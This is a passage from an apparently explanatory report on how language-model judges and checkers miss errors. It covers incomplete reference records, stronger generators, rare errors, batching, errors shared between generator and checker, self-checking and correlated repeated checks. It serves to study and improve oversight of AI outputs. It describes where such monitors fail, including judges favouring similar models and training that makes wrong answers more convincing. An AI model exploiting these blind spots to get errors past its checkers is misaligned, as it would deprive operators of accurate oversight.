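| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and this happened again when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half. The record had this effect even without a false statement. When the line read only "no replacement recorded", which was true, the judges caught 6, 10, 11 and 0 of the errors.

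A simple lookup in the incomplete record would catch half of the 48 errors. Given the same record, Gemini caught 25, only one more than the lookup, although it had caught 43 from the texts alone. If its catch rates stayed the same for other amounts of missing data, the record would have to be about 89% complete before it helped Gemini catch more errors. For Claude, which caught fewer from the texts alone, the record would have to be about 63% complete.

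The warning restored most of the catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues also included correct answers that cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such answers when given only the texts, none when given the record without the warning, and 8 again when the warning was added. It seems to have gone back to judging from the texts alone instead of weighing the record against them.

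Some misses were partly a labelling problem, as with the ordering agent. The reply format gave judges a fixed list of reasons to object to an answer. When Shah and colleagues added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 errors, most of which it had previously passed without comment. The other three judges chose it three times or fewer.

The experiment covers one type of error in one collection of documents, and 24 cases are too few to rank the judges. But incomplete records are common, so an operator who gives a judge a database to check against could easily lower *s* while trying to raise it. The rejection rate would also fall, which would look like an improvement in the outputs.

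### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

The mix of errors also changes when the generator improves. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by using 15 language models as both generators and checkers. The models answered questions from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each then judged answers from all 15 without seeing the answer key.

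Strong models tend to fail on harder questions, which could distort the comparison. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured *s* only on questions that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and took one wrong answer per question from each generator. On these questions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one.

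This pair shows an unusually clear drop, which may be partly because the checker and the strong generator belong to the same model family. But sensitivity fell for nearly all the checkers, and in all three subject areas, as generators got stronger. The pattern also held with different prompts, a much larger checker (Qwen3-235B), and checkers that reason at length before giving a verdict.

A checker catches some errors and misses others partly because weak models' mistakes are easier to spot. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability is 100%. A checker can reject this answer without solving the problem, because the answer contradicts itself. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking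 a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Zhou and colleagues used another model to search 98,782 wrong responses for contradictions, basic arithmetic mistakes and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these surface errors. This supports the explanation, but it is a correlation, because nobody removed the surface errors from the weak generators' answers to see whether *s* fell.

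Checkers rejected more correct answers on hard questions, which raised *f*. They often solved the question themselves and compared answers, so a checker that got a hard question wrong would reject a correct answer for not matching its own. *s* showed no consistent trend with difficulty except in the two reasoning models, which caught more errors on easier questions.

### What happens to the numbers after an upgrade

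Suppose a company replaces a weak generator with a strong one and keeps the same checker. The incoming error rate falls from 40% to 10%, and the checker's sensitivity, *s*, falls from 68% to 17%, as it did for Qwen2.5-72B. Assume for simplicity that the checker never rejects a correct output. The last column of the table shows what the company would infer if it still believed *s* was 68%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Old generator | New generator | New generator, as inferred with *s* = 68% |
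|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| Rejected | 272 | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong but accepted | 128 | 83 | 8 |
| Escaped error rate | 17.6% | 8.4% | 0.8% |

The rejection rate falls from 27.2% to 1.7%, a factor of 16, while the incoming error rate falls only by a factor of four. The upgrade cuts the error rate among accepted outputs by about half. But the company would think fewer than one in a hundred accepted outputs is wrong, when the true figure is about one in twelve.

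The checker is also much less useful with the new generator, where it lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.4%, than it was with the old one, where it lowered the rate from 40% to 17.6%.

A smaller improvement in the generator might not help the company's customers at all. If the upgrade cut the incoming error rate only to about 20%, and the checker's sensitivity fell by the same amount, the escaped error rate would stay at about 17.6%. The rejection rate would still drop to 3.5%, which would look like a large improvement.

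The mistake in the last column is reusing an old value of *s*. Lee and colleagues' correction for judge scores allows reuse if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that when this condition fails, even moderate differences between models can materially distort the corrected scores. The distortion was worse for comparisons between models than for estimates for a single model. An operator who changes the generator should therefore measure *s* again, even if the checker hasn't changed.

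### Evidence from newer models

The models in Zhou and colleagues' main experiment date from 2024 and 2025, so the 17% figure doesn't apply to current systems, but later studies support the direction of the effect.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked whether an answer's explanation helps a reader judge the answer. They compared explanations from three small models and four much stronger ones, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, with three inexpensive language models as the readers. The most accurate of the seven tended to give the least helpful explanations, and the difference came mostly from their wrong answers.

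Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through successive stages of training, so each model's size stayed constant. One stage trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. For one model on grade-school mathematics, they took the wrong answers that had fooled readers who saw no explanation, and then showed the readers the explanations. The readers reached the right verdict in 72% of these cases before the preference training and 60% after it. This suggests that training can make errors more convincing without making the model larger. The readers were fairly weak models, though, and stronger ones might have done better.

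In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps from solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems, then tested 29 checkers on the same steps. The weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. The two summary scores reported for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only 14% of the incorrect ones. The problems were harder and the generators stronger than in earlier tests, so this study, unlike Zhou and colleagues', can't separate the two causes.

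*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) sorted the errors in failed proofs and found that GPT-5.5 most often failed by choosing the wrong strategy (44% of its failures), while a weaker model most often made reasoning errors (46%). When the same two models acted as checkers, nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that both missed had errors of reasoning or structure. If checkers catch wrong strategies more easily than other errors, a stronger generator's mix of errors might be easier to check. The 90% figure doesn't establish that they do, because checkers will miss many errors of a common type even if they are good at catching it. A stronger model's reasoning errors may also be subtler than a weaker model's.

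Upgrading the checker along with the generator helps on average, but not in every case. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve more problems are generally better at checking them, but the benefit levelled off on hard problems. With strong generators, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a checker than a model with 7 billion parameters. More capable models aren't reliably better at specialized checking either. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer of the hard citation errors than two cheaper models from the same company. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that MedGemma, a model trained on medical data, did worse than the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size, particularly on wrong doses.

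### When errors become rare

A better generator also makes errors less common, so false alarms make up a larger share of the rejections even if *s* and *f* don't change, as happened with the Korean backlights. According to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, 63% of the best judge's warnings would be about real faults if 5% of a clinical system's actions were faulty. That share would fall to 25% if only 1% of the actions were faulty.

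People are also less likely to notice each error when errors are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first showed it. Participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In this report's terms, *s* fell from 93% to 70%.

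The two main explanations, which can both be true, are that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and that they want more evidence before they report a target.

A 2026 meta-analysis supports the idea of a stricter standard of evidence. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. There was no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from non-targets. (Psychologists call that ability "sensitivity" and write it *d′*, but it isn't the same as *s*, which also depends on how much evidence a person demands.)

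The shift may be smaller than the average suggests, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could also use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, since the others didn't report enough data.

A stricter standard for rejecting items lowers both *s* and *f*, which affects any estimate of errors based on the rejection rate. Suppose an inspector catches 93% of errors and wrongly rejects 6.4% of correct items when errors are common. In the standard model of such decisions, if the inspector becomes strict enough to miss 30% of errors, *f* falls to about 0.7%. If 1% of items are wrong, the inspector now rejects about 1.4% of all items. An operator still using the old values of *s* and *f* would calculate an impossible incoming error rate of −6% and notice the problem, but one who had assumed *f* = 0 throughout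 would get no such warning.

Feedback makes the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every image whether they were right than in studies without feedback. People who get this feedback mostly hear that there was no target. Misleading feedback can have the opposite effect. Kunar and colleagues asked students to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one, and told some students that they were missing about 40% of the cancers. Those students missed fewer cancers than students who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms.

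### Whether language-model judges have the same weakness

When a judge reads each output in a separate call, nothing carries over from earlier outputs. Given the same prompt, its chance of rejecting a particular wrong answer is the same however many correct answers came before. So the human tendency to miss more errors when errors are rare can't arise in this setting unless the prompt includes information about the other outputs.

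A checker can be told how common the errors are. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, tried something similar with models that decide which research papers belong in a literature review. They used five reviews, in which between 2.9% and 53% of the candidate papers were relevant. When the models read one paper at a time, telling them the true percentage changed at most 2.3% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's, and the changes had no consistent direction.

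Another way is to put many items in one prompt, which operators do to save money. Hida and colleagues found that this had a much larger effect. When Llama read papers in batches of 20, its inclusion rate rose by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in the four reviews where relevant papers were uncommon, and fell by 25 points in the review where about half the papers were relevant. People show the opposite pattern, reporting fewer targets when targets are rare. The model may have been drifting towards including a middling share of each batch.

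In one of the reviews, only 71 of the 2,048 papers were relevant. Batching led Llama to add 29 relevant papers and 72 irrelevant ones, and to drop 13 relevant ones. With relevant papers as the targets, this raised *s* by about 23 points and *f* by about 4.

This evidence is thin. Only one review had a balanced mix of relevant and irrelevant papers, and it also differed from the others in topic. GPT-5-mini showed the same drop on that review but no clear pattern on the rest. Judging relevance is also a different task from finding errors.

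Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how the other items in a prompt affect a verdict. They gave models 2,000 social-media comments to check for harm and 2,000 students' answers to grade, in random batches of 25. Sorting the same items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions by five small models. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, affected at most 8.4%. One model graded a student's answer as correct on its own, partly correct in two batches and correct again in a third, each time with high confidence. Four larger models changed fewer of their decisions, 6% to 15%.

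Standard measures of accuracy hardly changed when models read comments in batches instead of one at a time. Xie and Alanwar used AUROC, which measures how well a model's scores rank harmful comments above harmless ones, regardless of where the model draws the line between them. For the five small models, it moved by 0.033 or less. The share of comments that a model flagged could change much more. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it read them one at a time and 31% when it read them in batches. To an operator, that would look like a large drop in harmful comments, although the comments were the same.

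With batching, a judge's verdict can therefore depend on how common errors are, because a batch from a good generator contains fewer of them. Xie and Alanwar didn't vary the share of harmful comments, so their study doesn't show the direction of this dependence. They recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt and caching the shared instructions to recover most of batching's savings. Operators who use batches should measure *s* and *f* with the same batch size and a similar mix of items, since values from single-item tests may not apply.

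The people who run an automated pipeline could still introduce the human effect. When three out of four warnings are false, a team may well tell the judge to be less strict, which lowers *s* just as a radiologist's caution does. Errors are also rare among accepted outputs, so people who audit those outputs may miss a larger share of the errors than they would in a test where half the outputs were wrong.

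It can be hard to tell whether a checker misses more errors because they are rarer or because they are harder to catch, since an improvement in the generator usually changes both. An operator could separate the two by mixing a fixed set of wrong outputs with different numbers of correct ones. If the checker catches the same share of the wrong outputs in every mix, rarity isn't the cause.

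## Errors that generator and checker have in common

A stronger generator's errors tend to be harder for any checker to catch. Sensitivity can also be low because of the particular pairing of generator and checker. A *shared error* is one that the generator makes and the checker misses for the same reason, such as both models having learned a false claim from the same web pages. If the checker catches a smaller share of this generator's errors than of errors from other sources, the checker's mistakes depend on the generator's.

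A model may catch fewer of its own errors than of another model's partly because its own are harder to detect. An operator can check this by testing two models on both their own errors and each other's. Suppose model A catches 60% of its own errors and 80% of model B's, while B catches 60% of its own and 80% of A's. Neither model makes harder errors or checks better overall, so the 20-point gap comes from each model checking its own errors.

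### What a blind spot does to the estimate

With only one checker, the equations for *r* and *e* still hold when the generator and checker share errors, as long as *s* describes the errors that this generator makes. They give misleading results when an operator takes *s* from a benchmark whose errors came from other models or from people.

Suppose a checker caught 90% of the errors in a benchmark and never rejects correct outputs (*f* = 0). If it rejects 90 of 1,000 outputs (*r* = 9%), the operator infers that 100 outputs were wrong and that 10 of them got through, an escaped error rate of 1.1%.

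But suppose 30% of this generator's errors fall in a *blind spot*, a class of errors that the checker never rejects, even on repeated checks. The checker catches 90% of the rest, so its true sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The incoming error rate is then 9%/63%, or 14.3%. Of the 143 wrong outputs in every 1,000, 53 get through, and the escaped error rate is 5.8%, about five times the operator's estimate.

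The next table repeats the calculation for blind spots of different sizes. The checker rejects 90 outputs in every row.

| Share of errors in the blind spot | True *s* | Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Wrong but accepted | Escaped error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 100 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 63% | 143 | 53 | 5.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 200 | 110 | 12.1% |
| 70% | 27% | 333 | 243 | 26.7% |

These cases look the same in the log, because the checker never rejects errors in its blind spot. A change in the number of these errors over time wouldn't appear there either. If an update to the generator replaced another 43 correct outputs with blind-spot errors, the checker would still reject 90 of 1,000 outputs, and the escaped error rate would rise from 5.8% to 10.5%.

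### Independent programs that fail together

Software engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Engineers hoped that the programs' failures would be independent, so that two would rarely be wrong at once.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written independently need not fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on a given input. If two programmers never communicate, their programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is the mean of θ², which exceeds the square of the mean of θ by the variance of θ. The failures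 are independent only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The effect is much larger when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, the average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. Their figures imply that two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A voting system would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with 5 if failures were independent.

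The same reasoning applies to a generator and a checker. For each question, let *g* be the chance that the generator gets it wrong and *m* the chance that the checker misses a wrong answer to it. The average of *g* is *p*, and the checker's miss rate on this generator's errors is

1 − *s* = (average of *m*) + Cov(*g*, *m*)/*p*.

Cov(*g*, *m*) is positive when the checker does worst on the questions where the generator does worst. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the generator gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong. The checker misses 10% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of those to hard ones. A test set with equal numbers of wrong answers to easy and hard questions would give a miss rate of 30%. But 90% of the generator's errors are on hard questions, so the true miss rate is 46%. This can happen even if the two models share no training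 data.

The covariance can also be negative if the checker is strongest where the generator is weakest. Then *s* is higher on the generator's own errors than on the test set.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program passed 200 random tests and then ran on a million more inputs. All were right on more than 99% of the inputs, but on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together.

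Some engineers at the time proposed checking a safety-critical program by running a second version beside it and accepting the output whenever the two agreed. In Knight and Leveson's data, one program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program was right on 99.9% of all inputs, so if the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. As a check on the Virginia program, it could have caught an error only where the two wrong outputs differed.

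The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models in place of the students. The models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages from the original specification, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compares the two experiments and splits the new results by language. The table gives the number of inputs, out of a million, on which two or more programs failed.

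| Programs | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 by students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| 48 by coding agents, in all languages | 115 | 429 |
| The agents' 13 Pascal programs | 6 | 426 |
| The agents' 18 Python programs | 57 | 424 |
| The agents' 17 Rust programs | 6 | 424 |

Changing the language made almost no difference. The counts imply that on at least 416 of the 429 inputs, two or more programs failed in every language.

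The two research teams disagree about the cause. Knight and Leveson didn't think any of the shared faults they examined came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. Ron and colleagues trace many of the agents' joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the same specification. If they are right, vague instructions can cause shared errors, since a generator and a checker may well misread them in the same way.

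A second program was still useful. The agents' programs failed on an average of 387 inputs each, and majority votes among three of them failed on 131.

### Why language models make the same mistakes

Hard tasks and ambiguous instructions can lead any two workers to make the same errors. Language models may also share errors because they were trained on similar data, or because the checker rates answers written in its own style more highly. These causes are hard to separate, but some comparisons help.

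In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, and programs from the same model did so even more often. Both comparisons used the same problems, so difficulty can't explain why programs from the same model shared more failures. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all five came from one model.

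For questions with fixed answers, researchers can also measure how often two models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this with two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On Helm, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

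This agreement matters most when a judge solves the question itself and compares answers, because it then misses an error only if it makes the same one. If the judge also fails half of the questions the generator failed, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the generator's errors. If it chose its wrong answers at random, it would miss 17%.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that sharing a developer raised agreement on Helm by about 2 percentage points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the HuggingFace data, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared base architecture 7.6. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer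 on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. A few wrong options are more tempting than the rest, and people would probably pick them too. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce agreement, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same error. Accurate models would do this most often, so the link between accuracy and shared errors may be weaker than it looks.

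Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

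Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark open-ended answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge accepted more answers from models similar to itself. The relationship remained after they controlled for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65. This is only a correlation. To show that similarity itself makes judges more lenient, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, and they call finding one an open problem.

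Rejection rates can mislead when the judge and generator are related. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 29% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 33% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, answering 41% correctly compared with 51% for the Llama model. If those accuracies also held for the open-ended answers, at least 42% of the answers the judge accepted from Qwen2.5-7B were wrong, compared with at least 24% of those it accepted from Llama-3.1-70B.

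Goel and colleagues also compared each of 130 models only with similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but Goel and colleagues leave its cause open.

### When a model checks its own answers

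A checker should share the most errors with a generator when both are the same model. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, mathematics and factual recall. In the main comparison, 21 of the models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families. The measure was verifier gain (*p* − *e*), the amount by which checking lowers the error rate.

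Gains from checking were smallest when models checked their own answers and generally largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Extra training in reasoning made two generations of Qwen models more useful for checking other families' answers and less useful for checking their own.

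Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models check their work before giving an answer. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already removed the errors it can detect, it will be unable to detect most of those that remain.

Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers and then checks its own work. For 100 of those errors, each check has a 90% chance of catching the error. The model never catches the other 100, and it never rejects a correct answer.

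| | Answers without checking | Checks and corrects while answering |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in 1,000 | 200 | 110 |
| Rejected when the model checks again | 90 | 9 |
| Sensitivity of that check | 45% | 8% |
| Escaped error rate | 12.1% | 10.2% |

The rejection rate falls from 9% to 0.9%, while the escaped error rate hardly changes. An operator who saw the drop might easily conclude that errors had almost disappeared.

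Lu and colleagues' second explanation is that models favor solutions resembling their own. They measured the similarity between models' solutions using numerical representations of the text, and found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled the checkers' own. This measure mixes writing style with the content of the reasoning, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would have a third model reword each wrong answer without changing the mistake. If the checker then caught more errors, style would be part of the reason it had accepted them before.

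Whether a model corrects an error can depend on where the prompt places it, even when the text is identical. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. A model would correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but if its own reply already contained that statement, it would often end the reply without correcting it. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply.

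This gap can't come from missing knowledge, because the same models corrected the same errors when the errors appeared to come from someone else. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no gap. Tsui attributes the difference partly to training data, since ordinary training examples rarely show a writer noticing and fixing a mistake.

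Tsui calls the gap a blind spot, but the models can detect these errors under other conditions. The results for mistakes that models made naturally are more worrying for anyone who uses a model to check itself. When Tsui presented those mistakes as the user's, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. A separate call to the same model, which is how most judges work, presents the answer in much the same way. The judge's sensitivity could be higher than these figures, because it can reject an answer without finding the correct one, but a fresh prompt probably leaves many of the model's own errors undetected.

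### Judges with different designs

Most of the models in these studies are more than a year old, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested much newer models and found a similar problem, even though the judges they compared differed in design. Some were ordinary language models, and others were *decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning.

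The judges marked 5,003 items that had human verdicts, each an output paired with one grading criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong verdicts in which a decision model called Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven datasets with graded scales. They then checked how three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had marked the same items. Of the three models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

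Judges that are all a little too strict would often agree by chance. To allow for this, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each judge gave the same wrong mark to other items with the same criterion and human mark. From these rates, they expected 50% agreement. The language models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of Jev's errors and 80% of the Decider's.

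Shared training could be one reason. The code that Perplexity released for training the Decider labels artificial examples with an OpenAI model closely related to one of the judges. TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, doesn't disclose its training data.

The human marks are a weaker standard than an answer key. Where several people marked each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the markers disagreed about, so some of these errors may be reasonable verdicts that differed from the majority. The 96% figure covers only the most confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, agreement was 9 to 34 percentage points above the expected level, depending on the dataset.

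The confident errors still cause a practical problem, because operators often accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send only the doubtful ones to a better judge. On the graded scales, the judges repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, and those verdicts never reach the second judge. Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, sending Jev's doubtful cases to one of the three original language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

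### Choosing a checker with different gaps

Using a judge from another model family is easy, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest it usually helps. But the benefit may shrink as models improve, since both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that accurate models make similar mistakes even when different companies develop them. A judge from another family could also be worse at the task. If it catches 50% of the generator's errors and a judge from the generator's own family catches 55%, switching to it is no improvement, however different its training was.

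The value of *s* for the particular pair is therefore what matters. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each model-judge pair against trusted answers.

Changing only the prompt or the output format is less promising. Nogueira and colleagues found that the benefit of combining programs depended much more on the choice of model than on the programming language or prompt style. A prompt can still help if the judge has the knowledge but doesn't use it, as in Tsui's experiment with "Wait".

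Running a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's output. Tests also miss errors, but these gaps come from the choice of inputs. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, all 27 programs passed 200 random tests, and 21 of them later failed on at least one of a million inputs. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 has an 82% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests. With 5,000 tests, the chance is below 1%, so an operator can reduce these misses by using more computing time.

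More tests don't help if the expected results are wrong. When a model writes both a program and its tests, it may misread the instructions the same way in both, and the program will pass. Having a person write the expected results separately, or taking them from a trusted older version of the program, avoids this source of shared errors, though either set of results can still share other errors with the program.

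The value of an outside tool also depends on the task. A short program can check a completed Sudoku grid even if it can't solve one. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on logic and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. If neither the generator nor the checker has learned a drug's maximum dose, the checker's verdict adds little unless it can consult a reference work.

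A reference work can introduce shared errors too. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, an incomplete amendment record led judges to accept errors that they had caught when they had only the texts. If the generator had used the same record, it would probably have made those errors itself. An operator who gives both models the same database should expect them to share its mistakes, even if the models come from different companies.

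## Checking the same output more than once

An operator who worries about missed errors can check each output again, with the same judge or a different one. There are two common ways to combine the verdicts. In a *series*, an output goes out only if every check accepts it. On a *panel*, the judges vote and the majority decides.

The choice between a series and a vote matters most for errors that a judge usually misses. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of catching a particular error each time it reads the output. A series of five readings, in which one catch is enough, catches the error with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A vote among the same five readings catches it only 32% of the time, less often than a single reading, because at least three of the five have to catch it.

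*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on solutions to olympiad problems. Majority voting among repeated checks hardly changed the results, while rejecting a solution if any check found a flaw steadily improved them. The paper also reports that the system DeepSeekMath-V2 runs 64 independent checks on each candidate proof.

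### Errors that survive a series

If every check catches the same share *s* of whatever errors reach it, the share that survives *k* checks is (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With a sensitivity of 70%, 30% of errors survive one check, 9% survive two and 0.24% survive five.

In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) expresses the same result as odds. Each independent check that an output passes multiplies its odds of being correct by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*). If half the outputs are wrong and the checks never reject a correct one, the odds start at 1 to 1, and five checks raise them to about 411 to 1.

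Two checks of a wrong output are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. They aren't independent if some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose a generator produces 100 wrong outputs. The checker has a 15% chance of missing each of 80 of them and a 90% chance of missing each of the other 20, so its average miss rate is 30%.

| Checks | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | All errors left | If all were equally hard | Caught by the latest check |
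|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 | 9 | 40% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 2.7 | 18% |

The checker is equally good each time, but the first check removes most of the easy errors. Hard errors make up 20% of the errors that reach the first check, 60% at the second and 90% at the third. A sensitivity measured on all of the generator's errors therefore applies only to the first check. Eckhardt and Lee's programs failed together for the same mathematical reason, which is that some inputs were harder than others.

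### How quickly the errors run out

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out the general case. Each wrong output has its own miss probability, *m*, and survives *k* checks with probability *m*ᵏ. The share of all errors that survive is the average of *m*ᵏ, which statisticians call the *k*th *moment* of *m* and which can be written *M*ₖ. If the checks make no false rejections, the escaped error rate after *k* of them is

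*e*ₖ = *pM*ₖ/(1 − *p* + *pM*ₖ).

If *m*, the chance that a check misses an error, varies between errors, then the average of *m*ᵏ is larger than (the average of *m*)ᵏ for any number of checks *k* above one. The formula for independent checks is therefore right for the first check, but underestimates the share of errors that get through after each later one.

Han measures how much *m* varies by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output:

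*ρ* = Var(*m*)/(*m̄*(1 − *m̄*)),

where *m̄* is the average miss probability. The correlation is zero if all errors are equally hard. It is one if the checker either always catches an error or never does, and in that case repeating the check achieves nothing.

In Han's main example, half of the outputs are wrong, each check catches 70% of errors on average, and the correlation is 0.3. The miss probabilities follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The average and the correlation fully determine its shape. The last column below follows from the same formula.

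| Checks | Wrong among the accepted, if independent | Wrong among the accepted, with correlation 0.3 | Share of remaining errors the latest check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 70% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 49% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 14% |

After five checks, the true error rate is about 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. An operator would need 15 of these correlated checks to get the error rate below 1%, compared with four independent ones.

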